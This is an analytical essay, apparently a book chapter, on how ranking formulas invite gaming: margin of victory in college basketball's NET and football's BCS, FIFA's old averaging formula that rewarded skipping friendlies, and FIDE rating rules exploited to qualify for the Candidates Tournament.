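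The efficiency component undid much of this. Net efficiency is the number of points a team scores per 100 possessions minus the number it allows, and it had no cap. The two teams in a game have almost the same number of possessions, so net efficiency is in effect the margin of victory adjusted for pace. Suppose each team has 70 possessions and the winner leads by 10 in the last minute. If the winner then makes a three-pointer to win by 13, the capped margin stays at 10, but the winner's net efficiency for the game rises from about 14.3 to 18.6.

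In May 2020 the NCAA cut the five components to two, a results-based team value index and an efficiency figure now adjusted for opponent and location. It said the change would "increase accuracy and simplify" the ranking, according to CBS Sports' *NCAA announces changes to 'simplify' formula for college basketball's NET ratings*. Unlike the BCS, the NCAA chose to remove the capped margin, the only part of its formula designed to discourage running up the score.

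Over a 30-game season, that single late three-pointer raises a team's average efficiency by about 0.14 points per 100 possessions, and ten of them raise it by 1.4. The effect on the team's ranking depends on how close the teams' ratings are, and Feldman warns that ratings near the selection line often differ by less than their own uncertainty. The losing team has the same incentive, because cutting a 20-point defeat to 17 improves its efficiency just as much. The measure is distorted in Baker's sense because it rewards effort that can no longer affect the result.

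It is easier to show that the NET gives teams a reason to run up the score than to show that they do it for that reason. A player who shoots in the last seconds of a decided game may be thinking about the NET or may just want to score. The formula's secrecy also makes it harder for a coach to judge how much a late basket affects the rating. CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings* observed that after the 2020 change outsiders could calculate only the basic efficiency figure.

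The Torvik ratings, which the selection committee also consults, use a neater remedy than a cap. They leave out everything that happens after a game is mathematically decided. A cap of 10 points treats a team that leads by 25 for most of the game like one that pulls away in the last two minutes. Torvik's rule preserves that difference because it discards only baskets that couldn't have changed the result. A team can still improve its rating by building a big lead early, but it would want to do that anyway to win.

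### The best team and the most deserving team

In January 2017, Ken Pomeroy, whose ratings are among the best known in college basketball, attended an NCAA meeting on how to modernise selection. On his site, KenPom, he argued for choosing the field mainly by results rather than scores, even though his own ratings are built on points scored and allowed.

Pomeroy accepted that scoring margin in conference games predicts the winner of a conference tournament better than winning percentage does. Yet conferences seed those tournaments by record, and nobody proposes changing that. A league would not take the title from the team with the best record just because many of its wins were by one point.

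His reason was that selection by points would change the sport. If only points scored and allowed mattered, finishing one point ahead would have no special value. A trailing team would have no particular reason to foul deliberately or attempt long shots in the last minute, since these tactics risk a heavier defeat for a small chance of winning.

Pomeroy also explained that the margin is informative because teams are trying to win, and they build leads so that the game won't depend on the last possession. The margin is a by-product of that effort, and may become less informative once teams pursue it as a goal. Coaches already have some reason to extend a lead, as Pomeroy acknowledged, so rewarding the margin would strengthen an existing incentive.

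Sagarin and the BCS disagreed partly about what a ranking was for. Massey agreed with Sagarin that a fuller rating would include scores, but thought the BCS's purpose was to match the teams that "most deserve to play for the national championship". Feldman separates the two aims and also distinguishes selecting the field from seeding it, which means deciding who plays whom. A committee can reasonably admit teams for what they have achieved and then use forecasts of strength to keep the best ones apart in the early rounds. Feldman reports that the basketball committee relies more on results for selection and more on predictive ratings for seeding. Teams still have some incentive to pad the score, because a good seed is valuable, but a worse seed hurts a team less than missing the tournament.

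The NCAA now gives the committee both predictive and results-based measures alongside the NET. The predictive ones are Pomeroy's and Torvik's ratings and ESPN's Basketball Power Index (BPI). One of the results-based measures, wins above bubble, is a team's wins minus the number that an average team on the edge of selection, or "on the bubble", would be expected to win against the same schedule. A team with 20 wins scores +1 if a bubble team would be expected to win 19. Elo also subtracts an expected result from an actual one, but it uses the expected result for the team being rated instead of a hypothetical bubble team.

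| Bubble team's chance of beating the opponent | Credit for a win | Change for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| 60% | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| 20% | +0.80 | −0.20 |

Under a results-based measure, a one-point win earns the same credit as a 30-point win, so a coach gains nothing from a late basket in a decided game. Scores can still help to establish how good the opponents were. ESPN's strength of record, for example, estimates how likely a typical 25th-ranked team would be to match a team's record against the same schedule. The estimate comes from ESPN's Basketball Power Index, which uses points. A team's margins therefore affect how much credit others get for beating it but barely affect its own, so the measure uses the information in scores while giving teams little reason to run them up. If anything, crushing an opponent makes that opponent look weaker and the win less impressive.

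Wins above bubble doesn't solve Boise State's problem. A team that wins all 30 of its games against opponents a bubble team would beat 95 per cent of the time scores only +1.5, because the bubble team would average 28.5 wins. A team that goes 20–10 against a schedule where the bubble team would average 18 wins scores +2. The unbeaten team might be much stronger, but it couldn't have scored higher against its schedule. Pomeroy thought this justified a small role for predictive measures, and gave Wichita State and Stephen F. Austin as examples of strong teams whose conferences offered them few chances for a good win late in the season.

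The Kevin Pauga Index (KPI) is usually grouped with the results-based measures, but it still takes margin of victory into account, because it adjusts the value of each game by the team's share of the total points scored.

### The football playoff

Football replaced the BCS with the College Football Playoff (CFP), and a committee now selects and ranks the teams. The *CFP Selection Committee Protocol and Voting Process* directs members to consider how teams fared against common opponents "without incenting margin of victory" and says that no single metric will guide them.

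An instruction of this kind is weaker than the 2002 ban. The BCS could require computer programs that didn't use scores, even if it never inspected them, but a committee member who has watched a team win by 40 points can't forget it. Members vote by secret ballot, so outsiders can't check whether a large margin influenced an individual vote. A coach's decisions late in a decided game will depend on what the coach thinks the committee notices.

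The College Football Playoff (2025) later gave the committee a metric called record strength, which assesses how a team performed against its schedule. A team gets a large reward for beating a strong opponent and a small penalty for losing to one. Against a weak opponent, the reward for winning is small and the penalty for losing is large. The announcement gave no formula, but the metric follows the same pattern as wins above bubble. It should make hard games more attractive to teams that might otherwise schedule easy ones. However, the protocol still describes the committee's task as selecting "the best teams", and what a team has achieved is only a partial guide to how good it is.

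## The FIFA ranking and the friendly matches teams avoided

From 2006 to 2018, FIFA, the governing body of world football (soccer), ranked men's national teams with a method that predicted results less accurately than the available alternatives and rewarded teams for not playing friendly matches. FIFA therefore did not face the tradeoff that college football's officials made when they gave up information to discourage bad conduct.

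Friendlies are matches that belong to no competition. Coaches use them to try out players and tactics, and national federations earn money from them. But federations also cared about the ranking, because it determined seeding. For the 2018 World Cup draw, for example, FIFA sorted the teams by rank into four sets called pots, then drew one team from each pot into each group. A team in the first pot therefore couldn't meet the others in that pot during the group stage.

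### How a good result could lower the average

Lasek, Szlávik and Bhulai (2013), in *The predictive power of ranking systems in association football*, give the old formula for a team's points from one match:

$$P = M \times I \times T \times C$$

M was 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The importance of the match, I, ranged from 1 for a friendly to 4 for a World Cup match, with a qualifier at 2.5. T was 200 minus the opponent's rank, except that it was 200 for the top team and never less than 50. C was the average of the strengths that FIFA assigned to the two teams' continental confederations, which were between 0.85 and 1. FIFA averaged a team's points within each of the past four years, then added the four averages, giving the latest year the most weight.

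theScore's *FIFA rankings review could lose 'loophole' used by top seed Poland* worked out two results for a European team in 2017. A draw with Scotland in a World Cup qualifier earned 1 × 2.5 × 171 × 0.99, or about 423 points. A draw with Germany, the top-ranked team, in a friendly earned 1 × 1 × 200 × 0.99, or 198. Suppose a team had drawn ten qualifiers against opponents like Scotland, for an average of 423. If it then held Germany to a draw in a friendly, its average over eleven matches fell to 403.

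Winning a friendly could lower a team's rating. A friendly could never earn more than 600 points, and in August 2014 Chile was averaging 673.61 for the year. *An analytics approach to the FIFA ranking procedure* (Cea, Durán and colleagues, 2019) points out that Chile would have lowered its rating by beating the best team in the world in a friendly.

FIFA's averaging was at fault because it multiplied a qualifier's points by 2.5 but still divided as if the qualifier were one match. If FIFA had counted each qualifier as 2.5 matches, the draw with Germany would have raised the team's average slightly, from 169.3 to 170.4. Under the old formula the draw lowered the average, even though a draw with Germany is good evidence that a team is strong. This one mistake made the ranking less informative and gave teams a reason to avoid friendlies.

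A team could gain only so much by avoiding friendlies. If it played fewer than five matches in a year, FIFA still divided its points by five.

### The teams that benefited

For the 2014 World Cup, FIFA seeded the host, Brazil, along with the top seven teams in the October 2013 ranking. Switzerland came seventh with 1138 points, two more than the Netherlands and Italy. Cea and colleagues report that Switzerland had played three friendlies in the previous year, the Netherlands five and Italy six. They calculate that Chile, which came 12th, would have come second if it had played no friendlies. The Set Pieces' *Beating the system* argued that England could have earned a seeding by cancelling one game.

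Romania and Wales cut back on friendlies before the July 2015 draw for European World Cup qualifying. Romania played one in the preceding year and Wales played none, according to The Day's *Romania, Wales set to be surprise World Cup top seeds*. Romania had hired a consultant to explain the ranking, and its federation president, Razvan Burleanu, said he had been "interested to see how FIFA calculated the rankings". Both teams entered the first pot, while Italy and France went into the second. Four years earlier Wales had been in the lowest of six pots. Slovakia missed the first pot by only 6.34 points, and Italy missed it after losing a friendly to Portugal, according to UEFA's briefing *FIFA World Cup European draw*.

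Poland played one friendly between the 2016 European Championship and November 2017. FIFA's *Close-up on Final Draw procedures* confirmed that the October 2017 ranking alone set the pots for the World Cup finals, and Poland was sixth in that ranking. CBS Sports' *Russia World Cup draw* listed Poland in the first pot, and Spain (eighth) and England (12th) in the second. Poland could still have drawn Spain or England, but it could not meet Germany, Brazil, Portugal, Argentina, Belgium or France in the group stage. It drew Colombia, Senegal and Japan, and finished last in the group. Romania and Wales failed to qualify.

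The evidence of intent is strongest for Romania, because its president discussed the plan. Wales went 17 months without a friendly, which is hard to explain as an accident. For Switzerland and Poland, the evidence is mainly their fixture lists. All four teams also needed good results. Romania, for instance, was unbeaten in its European Championship qualifiers.

By September 2017, the official FIFA ranking and an Elo ranking differed widely for some teams. According to The Ringer's *How to Game the FIFA Rankings*, Wales was 13th in the FIFA ranking but 24th in Elo. Italy, which had played eight friendlies since the start of 2016, was 17th in the FIFA ranking and eighth in Elo.

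### Elo predicted results better

Lasek and colleagues had already tested the official ranking against other rating systems. They used each system's pre-match ratings to forecast 979 internationals played between April 2011 and May 2012. They scored the forecasts mainly by binomial deviance, a penalty that grows as a forecast puts more probability on the wrong result. The other systems included the Elo ratings on EloRatings.net and the Elo formula that FIFA itself used for women's teams, both of which took goals and home advantage into account.

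| System | Binomial deviance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| EloRatings.net | 1.263 |
| FIFA's women's formula | 1.267 |
| FIFA's women's formula, ignoring goal difference | 1.293 |
| FIFA's official men's ranking | 1.368 |
| FIFA's women's formula, starting every team at 1500 | 1.370 |
| Forecasting a draw every time | 1.596 |

The women's formula beat the men's ranking even with goals left out, and their 90 per cent confidence intervals didn't overlap. The Elo systems also did better on a second measure, squared error, but there the intervals overlapped. The women's formula did well when teams started with their 2006 FIFA points, but no better than the official ranking when all teams started with equal points.

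These matches took place before Romania and Wales, the best-known cases of avoidance, cleared friendlies from their calendars, so the ranking was already a poor predictor by then. Lasek and colleagues warned that a federation with a better predictive model could climb the ranking by choosing its friendlies carefully. Abernethy (2018), in *Dynamic Network 3*, cites later work by Lasek arguing that Ukraine could have reached a higher seeding pot for the 2016 European Championship this way.

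FIFA could have fixed the old formula without adopting Elo. Cea and colleagues built a reference ranking of the 32 teams at the 2014 World Cup by simulating a tournament in which they all played each other. The official ranking's weighted squared distance from this reference was 35.6. It fell to 31.3 when friendlies were dropped from the formula, and to 23.0 when a win also earned two points instead of three. Leaving out friendlies would have removed the reason to avoid them and made the ranking more accurate.

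### The 2018 formula

FIFA replaced the average with a running total in August 2018:

$$P = P_{\text{before}} + I \times (W - W_e)$$

This is the Elo update, with W for the result, Wₑ for the expected result and I in place of K. A rating gap has less effect on the expected result than in chess, because FIFA divides it by 600 instead of 400. I is 5 for a friendly outside the dates reserved for internationals, 10 for a friendly on those dates, 25 for a qualifier, and up to 60 for the last rounds of a World Cup. In FIFA's example, a team with 1300 points beats one with 1500 in a qualifier. The winner's expected result was 0.32, so it gains 25 × 0.68, or 17 points, and the loser drops 17.

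FIFA kept the teams in their existing order, giving the top team 1600 points and each team after that 4 fewer than the one before. On that scale, the results from the earlier example look quite different for a team ranked sixth.

| Result | Old formula: points entering the average | New formula: change in total |
|---|---|---|
| Draw with Scotland (29th) in a qualifier | 423 | −2.2 |
| Draw with Germany (1st) in a friendly | 198 | +0.2 |
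| Win over Germany in a friendly | 594 | +5.2 |

FIFA listed "the ability of teams to influence ranking position by avoiding friendly matches" among its reasons for changing the formula. It also wanted a formula that was easy to understand, more accurate and fairer to teams outside Europe and South America. In Abernethy's example, the old confederation factor meant Australia would earn only 92.5 per cent of the points Chile earned for the same win over Brazil.

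We Global Football, a firm that advised federations on the ranking, welcomed the end of averaging in *A Scathing Review of FIFA's new ELO Rankings* but predicted that teams would hardly move for years. It assumed that teams would start with their old points, which would have left a gap of 750 points between first and 28th. Under the starting points FIFA used, the gap was 108 points.

### What the new formula leaves out

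The new formula doesn't account for goal difference or home advantage, so a 7–0 win counts the same as a 1–0 win, whether at home or away. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, used 2,964 matches from June 2018 to October 2021 to measure how these omissions affect the formula's predictions. They rated teams throughout the period and counted how often each version of the formula correctly predicted the outcome (win, draw or loss) of matches in the second half of the period.

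| Version | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| FIFA's formula | 50% |
| Equal weight for every match | 52% |
| Equal weights and a smaller rating scale | 54% |
| The same, with home advantage | 58% |
| The same, with an explicit model of draws | 61% |
| The same, with goal difference | 62% |

The versions were tuned on the same matches used to score them, which slightly overstates the improvements, but the pattern is still useful. Counting goal difference added only about one percentage point and would give strong teams a reason to run up the score, so FIFA lost little by leaving it out. Allowing for home advantage added about four percentage points and wouldn't reward any bad conduct. FIFA's document gives no specific reason for omitting either, though simplicity was one of its general aims.

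The importance weights made predictions slightly worse, and Szczecinski and Roatis recommend removing them. But a low weight on friendlies also lets a coach try out a weakened team without risking many points, a benefit their test doesn't cover. This is a reason to underweight friendlies even if they are as informative as other matches.

FIFA also decided that a team can't lose points in the knockout rounds of a final tournament, to protect teams that get that far. The rule discards some of the best evidence about the strongest teams, because they meet in those rounds. Szczecinski and Roatis found that it had saved Belgium 85 points over four matches, two against France and two against Italy. Without the rule, Belgium would have ranked third instead of first. They argue that teams need this protection only because FIFA gives late rounds so much weight.

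The rule also inflates the totals, because the winner of a knockout match still gains points while the loser loses none. Together with a similar rule for penalty shoot-outs, it added 1,739 points across 124 matches. *The allocation of FIFA World Cup slots* (2023) raises the possibility of a vicious circle, in which confederations with many World Cup teams play more knockout matches, where their ratings can't fall, and so stay dominant. The rule applied again in the 2026 World Cup final, which Spain won 1–0 against Argentina. IANS's *Spain stay atop FIFA rankings; Portugal rise to fifth* (2026) reported that the win largely explained why Spain overtook Argentina at the top, but Argentina lost no points for the defeat. Without the rule, a team that lost to an evenly rated opponent at that stage would lose 30 points.

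### Whether avoiding matches still pays

A team that doesn't play now keeps its total. Indonesia, for example, had no match in the November 2026 window and stayed on 1166.50 points (Skor.id, *Tidak Bermain di FIFA Matchday, Ranking Timnas Indonesia Stagnan*, 2026). If the ratings are accurate, a friendly leaves a team's total unchanged on average, so a strong team no longer rises in the ranking by skipping friendlies.

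Skipping a friendly can still protect a narrow lead, as not playing did for Magic players just above the cut-off for an invitation. Kommersant's *Рейтинг национальных сборных FIFA* (2026) lists Croatia 15th in the November 2026 ranking, 0.66 points ahead of the United States. Croatia would lose about 0.9 points if it drew a friendly against a team rated 100 points lower. If 15th place determined Croatia's seeding pot and the deadline was close, Croatia would have a reason not to play. But this affects only teams near a boundary, and a team can never lose as many as 10 points in a friendly. Under the old formula, most friendlies hurt a strong team's ranking whatever its position.

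Because the FIFA ranking ignores home advantage, teams also have an incentive to play friendlies at home. Cea and colleagues estimated that home advantage was worth about 30 ranking places, or 120 points on FIFA's starting scale. If so, a team that hosts an equally rated opponent in a friendly gains about 1.1 points on average, and the visitor loses as much. Adjusting for home advantage would remove this incentive and improve the ranking's predictions.

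It is hard to tell how much the new formula itself changed teams' schedules. Friendlies made up 48 per cent of the internationals that Cea and colleagues collected from 2005 to 2013, but only 34 per cent of those in Szczecinski and Roatis's later data. Another 15 per cent of the later matches were in the Nations Leagues, new competitions that took over many of the dates for friendlies from September 2018. A 2017 Reuters story published by SBS, *FIFA rankings 'loophole' likely to disappear after World Cup draw*, had predicted that these competitions would leave little room for friendlies in Europe and North America. Teams there would have had fewer friendlies to avoid even if FIFA had kept the old formula.

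In March 2026 FIFA (2026) began updating the ranking live during matches but did not change the formula. The November results support this. According to Vetogate's *إسبانيا في الصدارة وتراجع منتخب مصر، فيفا يعلن تصنيف المنتخبات لشهر نوفمبر* (2026), Spain lost 8.68 points when England beat it 3–2 in Spain in the Nations League. The published totals imply that Spain had 2013.16 points before the match and England 1930.22, which gives Spain an expected result of 0.579. Multiplying that by 15, the weight for a Nations League group match, gives 8.68 without adjusting for the one-goal margin or for Spain playing at home.

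## Chess ratings and qualification for the Candidates Tournament

Eight players compete in the Candidates Tournament, and the winner challenges the world chess champion. Most qualify through other tournaments, but FIDE also used ratings to fill a place in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 events. Ratings were a good guide to who belonged in the tournament, but once a place depended on them, leading players had reason to avoid games, arrange them at short notice or seek out opponents rated a thousand points below them. FIDE first changed the rating formula and then, in July 2026, abolished the place awarded by rating.

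### Why a rating is a good guide

A rating measures a chess player's strength better than any one tournament result because it uses more games and adjusts each one for the opponent. If evenly matched grandmasters draw half their games, luck would typically shift a player's apparent strength by about 65 rating points over the 14 games of a Candidates Tournament. Luck would typically shift a rating with K = 10 by only about 20 points if the player's strength stayed the same, because the rating also reflects earlier games.

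Even a 20-point difference is larger than some of the gaps between the top players. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Ratings are therefore better for identifying players strong enough for the Candidates than for ranking them.

FIDE's ratings also exaggerate differences in strength. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, found in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024) that players with a 200-point advantage had scored 68 per cent over five years, not the 76 per cent that FIDE's table predicts. He mainly blames newcomers' first ratings, which are often too low, so they then take points from established players. This widens the gaps between ratings more than it changes the order of players, and the table is more accurate for games between masters.

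### Sitting on a rating

A player's FIDE rating doesn't fall when they don't play. Under the 2017 regulations, for example, a player was classed as inactive after a year without a rated game, but their last published rating remained valid. The player leading the race for a Candidates place awarded by rating therefore has the same reason not to play as a Magic player just above the cut-off for an invitation.

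Players who are behind in the rating race have to take risks. In December 2023 Leinier Dominguez needed one more rating point to overtake Wesley So for the rating place in the 2024 Candidates, and entered an open tournament, which admits players of any strength, in Sitges, Spain. He lost 4.7 points by drawing two games against lower-rated opponents. He withdrew halfway through because he was "simply risking too much", according to *Dominguez Drops Out; Firouzja Makes Late Bid For Wesley So's Candidates Spot* (2023). The grandmaster Jacob Aagaard, quoted by ChessBase (2023), pointed out that Dominguez was also risking invitations to other events, and called a rating system "clearly sick" if a top player is better off not playing.

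FIDE tried to prevent this by requiring a minimum number of games, 30 in the year before the 2022 Candidates and 40 before the 2026 event. A leader could no longer sit out the whole year. But every rated game counted equally toward the minimum, so a player who was short of games could look for those least likely to lower their rating.

### Games arranged to order

The requirement nearly kept Ding Liren of China, a future world champion, out of the Candidates. In March 2022 FIDE banned the Russian grandmaster Sergey Karjakin over his public statements about the war in Ukraine, and the rules gave his place to the highest-rated eligible player. That would have been Ding, but pandemic travel restrictions had limited him to four games since June 2021 (ChessBase, 2022). The Chinese Chess Association quickly organised two tournaments and a match, and Ding played 28 games between 27 March and 24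 April (Chessdom, 2022).

The main purpose of these games was to make Ding eligible, but in this case his rating was still a good guide to his strength, even though it was based largely on old games. FIDE's *The Players* (2023) records that he finished second in the Candidates. This led to a title match when Carlsen declined to defend the championship, and Ding won the match.

In December 2023 Alireza Firouzja needed rating points rather than more games to overtake Wesley So. His club in Chartres, France, hastily organised two-game matches against three veterans. FIDE gave their average rating as 2497, while Firouzja's was 2750. Under the rating formula, the favourite's expected score at that gap is about 81 per cent, or 4.9 out of 6. Firouzja scored 5½, which would have earned him about 6 rating points, but a draw in the last game left him just behind So.

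Such a match can be unfair even though, if ratings are accurate, it leaves the favourite's rating unchanged on average. A player who is behind can keep arranging games until a good run puts him ahead, and then stop. The organiser can also choose opponents whose ratings are out of date. Sonas (2023), in a supplement to his proposals for FIDE, found that players over 38 tended to score more than two percentage points below what their ratings predicted. If that holds for grandmasters, a younger player would gain an average of at least 1.2 rating points from six games against such opponents.

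The US Chess Federation asked FIDE not to rate the Chartres matches, according to ChessBase (2023), and FIDE left them unrated. Firouzja then entered an open tournament in Rouen and won all seven games. The Week in Chess' *15th Rouen Open 2023 (Games and Results)* (2023) reported that this put him a couple of rating points ahead of So, enough for the last place in the Candidates.

For the 2026 event, FIDE's *Changes to qualification paths for the Candidates Tournament* based the rating place on a player's average rating over six months, to stop players from relying on a "last chance" tournament in December. A player who gains 12 points in the last month raises a six-month average by only 2. The latest rating already reflects earlier results, so averaging underweights recent games and probably makes the ranking slightly less accurate.

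### The prisoner ranked second in America

Long before Chartres, Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, raised his chess rating by playing nearly all his games against other inmates. He was rated 1825 in 1959, according to *Claude Bloodgood (1937-2001)* (Wall, 2020). By 1997 his rating had reached 2759, and Lichess notes that only Gata Kamsky was rated higher in the United States. Angie's Diary's *Claude Bloodgood* says the rating technically qualified him for an invitation to the closed US championship.

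Critics alleged that inmates lost to newcomers on purpose to raise their ratings, and that Bloodgood then beat the newcomers to take the points. He denied it. In the publisher's synopsis in Blackwell's listing for *The Tactical Grob*, a former accuser concludes that such crude manipulation couldn't have worked among so many prisoners.

Bloodgood said he had simply been the strongest player in the prison system, and had warned the US Chess Federation that its formula inflated ratings in a closed pool. His account is plausible, because the Elo scale places a player who scores 99 per cent about 800 points above the opposition. Someone who beat almost everyone in a pool rated around 1900 could therefore reach 2700 without rigging games. Elo measures strength relative to opponents, and a closed pool has no games against outsiders to show whether its ratings are too high.

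### Nakamura's forty games

FIDE gave the 2026 rating place to the player with the highest average rating on the lists from August 2025 to January 2026, provided they had played at least 40 games over twelve months. Carlsen had left the championship cycle and Caruana had already qualified, so the rating of Nakamura, the world number two, was high enough. But Nakamura had played only a few classical (slow) games in 2025, so he had to reach 40 without losing many rating points.

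Nakamura won every game at the Louisiana State Championship and the Iowa Open, where some opponents were rated as low as 1800. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reported that he gained nine rating points from 11 wins. *Nakamura shares first place at Dulles Open, is now eligible for Candidates'* (Colodro, 2025) reported that he then scored 5½ out of 6 in Canada and 4½ out of 5 at the Washington Dulles Open in November, which brought him to 40 games.

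Weak opponents suited Nakamura because they made his results more predictable. Over 20 games against players of his own strength, luck alone would typically have moved his rating by about 16 points. He also said that he had no time for tournaments of nine rounds or more and earned much more from streaming than from playing. As with one-sided football games, a win by a heavy favourite is weak evidence of strength, so the games met FIDE's requirement but gave little evidence of whether Nakamura still deserved a rating above 2800.

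Carlsen called the plan "shameless" but "probably the right thing to do". FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, thought it fair for Nakamura, the world number two, to play in the Candidates. But in Firstpost's *'We though better of our top players'* (2025), he complained that Nakamura had gained rating points as well as games, and thought he could have found a tournament with some grandmasters and international masters in it.

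### The 400-point rule

Nakamura's extra points came from a rule that treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score could never exceed 92 per cent. With K = 10, every win earned at least 10 × (1 − 0.92), or 0.8 points, however weak the opponent.

*Elo oddities* (ChessBase, 2012) quotes experts who disagreed about why FIDE introduced the cap. Sonas understood it was meant to encourage top players to enter open tournaments. John Nunn, a grandmaster and mathematician, said it was meant to stop players from losing points by winning a game, which could happen when FIDE rated a whole tournament using the opponents' average rating. FIDE now rates each game separately, so a win can't lower a rating even without a cap.

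The article followed a tournament in Colombo where Li Chao, rated 2693, won all nine games against mostly weak opponents and gained 5.6 points. Ken Thompson, a computer chess pioneer, doubted that anyone could exploit the rule for long, since a player would lose many times more points from one mistake than they had gained from each win. When the cap applies, the higher-rated player loses 4.2 points for a draw, which cancels more than five wins, and 9.2 for a loss.

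Whether farming raises a player's rating therefore depends on how often strong players fail to beat much weaker ones. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives Sonas's figures for players rated 2600 to 2799 against opponents below 2000. From January 2022 to April 2023, the favourites scored 192 points from 199 games, or 96.5 per cent. Without a cap, their expected score against such opponents is close to 100 per cent, and it reaches 100 once the gap exceeds 735 points.

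| Rule | Expected score per game | Expected score from 13 games | Rating change for scoring 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-point cap | 92% | 11.96 | +5.4 |
| 500-point cap | 96% | 12.48 | +0.2 |
| 600-point cap | 98% | 12.74 | −2.4 |
| No cap | 100% | 13.00 | −5.0 |

A normal performance gains about 5 rating points with the 400-point cap and loses about 5 without it. Neither rule matches the true scoring rate of 96.5 per cent, but a 500-point cap, one of two alternatives Sonas suggested, comes very close. It would have made the ratings more accurate and removed most of the reward for farming, without penalising strong players for entering an open tournament.

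By 2022–23, the 400-point cap, which sets the favourite's expected score at 92 per cent, was almost exactly right on average. Sonas looked at all games in which a favourite rated 2400 to 2799 outrated the opponent by at least 412 points, the gap at which the cap starts to matter. The favourites scored more than 95 per cent in 2010–11, 94.2 per cent in 2016–17 and 92.1 per cent in 2022–23. But they still did better against the weakest of these opponents, and a player looking for points could choose to play only those opponents.

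FIDE had already tried to stop this in January 2022, when it began letting players benefit from the cap only once per tournament. ChessBase reported that at Rouen, Firouzja gained 0.8 points for beating a player rated 1686 but nothing for beating one rated 1858. Sonas advised FIDE to drop the once-per-tournament limit because it hurt a much larger group of ordinary favourites, who were scoring less than 92 per cent. FIDE dropped it in March 2024, 18 months before Nakamura went to Louisiana.

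### A jump at 2650

On 1 October 2025 FIDE (2025) removed the cap for players rated 2650 or above and kept it for everyone else. A player rated 2649 who scores 12.5 out of 13 against very weak opponents therefore gains about 5 points, while a player rated 2650 with the same score loses about 5. Under the new rule, Nakamura shared first place at Dulles but his rating fell three points to 2810 (*Martinez Surges In December 2025 FIDE Ratings*, 2025).

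Sonas called the change "a clear disincentive" for elite players to enter open tournaments. They still cannot lose points by winning, but they can expect their ratings to fall if they perform only as well as such players normally do. In *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, TarjeiJS quotes the international master Levy Rozman asking how players can earn invitations to elite events if they have no incentive to play open tournaments at home.

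Sutovsky replied that players above 2650 rarely meet low-rated opponents anyway, and should prove themselves against "opponents of comparable strength". Grandmasters rated between 2500 and 2650, who play mostly in large open tournaments, would keep the cap. He said Nakamura had triggered the change, but that FIDE had found at least five other players above 2650 who regularly played strings of very weak opponents in 2024–25. He acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations, which he considered unnecessary.

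If Sutovsky is right that these players rarely enter such tournaments, the change won't keep many of them away. Even Sonas, whose main worry was the jump at 2650, did not strongly oppose it. But the new rule did not remove Nakamura's reason for his trip, because he needed games more than points and those games still counted.

The English grandmaster David Howell proposed a minimum average rating for opponents that would apply only to Candidates qualification. This would have closed the loophole without changing anyone's rating. A player could still have met the minimum by mixing a few very strong opponents with many weak ones, but a minimum for each opponent would prevent that.

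FIDE already had another remedy for rapid and blitz chess, which have shorter time limits. Since December 2024, its rules have excluded games from rating when the players are 600 or more points apart and one is rated above 2600, so an elite player should have nothing to gain or lose from such a game. TarjeiJS reported that, because of a technical error, FIDE kept rating these games until September 2025, when it took the points back. A similar rule for classical chess would also have kept such games out of Nakamura's 40, because FIDE counted only rated games. However, it would discard the evidence from the occasional upset.

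### Rating decay

None of these rules would affect a player who reaches a high rating and then stops playing. Grandmaster Hans Niemann wants FIDE to introduce rating decay, which would gradually lower the ratings of inactive players. He argues that top players can now keep their ranking with very few games a year, which stops younger ones from challenging them. *FIDE eyes ‘rating decay’ after Hikaru Rule, posing challenge for Magnus Carlsen* (Rajendran, 2025) reports that Sutovsky confirmed in October 2025 that FIDE was working on the idea. FIDE also asked leading players how many games a year an active player should have to play. Its president, Arkady Dvorkovich, said in Chessdom's *Dvorkovich, “It is not Nakamura’s fault”* that ratings should represent players' strength "right now, not five years ago".

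The grandmaster Keith Arkell, in comments Sonas published, gave a reason to think decay would make ratings more accurate. Active players' ratings had drifted down for 12 years as underrated newcomers took points from them, while inactive players had lost none. An inactive player rated 2500 could therefore be weaker than an active one rated 2400.

But decay would make some players' ratings less accurate. Sonas found that players tended to outperform their ratings until about age 29 and fall short of them afterwards, so a year's absence is a reason to lower the estimate of a 45-year-old's strength but perhaps to raise a 16-year-old's. Decay would also have lowered Ding's rating in 2022, when it was still a good guide to his strength. And if any rated game stopped the decay, players would have a new reason to arrange easy games.

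### FIDE removes the place

By December 2025 Carlsen was calling it "insane" to make a player as strong as Nakamura enter small tournaments to qualify. In World Chess' *Carlsen and FIDE Are At Each Others' Throats Again* (2025), Sutovsky answered that the 40-game requirement had been "too modest, easy to game" and said he would propose abolishing the rating place. Nakamura had also said there should be no rating place. After the Chartres matches, Crowther (2023) had argued in *Chartres Firouzja Noel Matches 2023 (Games and Results)* that players should preferably qualify by doing well in tournaments.

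FIDE (2026) announced on 14 July that two players will qualify for the 2028 Candidates through each of four routes: the Grand Swiss, the World Cup, the new Total Chess World Championship Tour and the FIDE Circuit, which combines results from many tournaments over two years. FIDE described this as a system "based entirely on competitive performance".

Some accuracy was lost, because a place won in one tournament depends on fewer games than a rating does, and so more on luck. Carlsen fairly objects that the Candidates should include the best players, but only one place in eight had depended on rating, and Vincent Keymer, Arjun Erigaisi and Firouzja all missed the 2026 event even though that place still existed. The Circuit should recover some of the lost accuracy, since it counts up to 12 results per player.

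FIDE still uses ratings to measure the strength of tournaments. The Circuit bases the value of a result partly on the average rating of the top 12 players in the event, according to *FIDE Circuit Becomes 2-Year Qualification Cycle* (2026). This resembles how strength of record uses scores in college basketball, because a player's high rating mainly makes a tournament more valuable to everyone in it.

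Ratings still bring some direct rewards, such as invitations. Norway Chess's *Qualification Pilot 2026* lists rating as one way to enter the trial event for the Total Chess tour. FIDE has made it harder to arrange games at short notice. Its Qualification Commission must approve any match before FIDE rates it, and organisers must register a tournament 30 days ahead if it includes a player rated above 2700. In March 2026, FIDE removed one of Karjakin's matches from the rating list for breaking the 30-day rule (FIDE, 2026).

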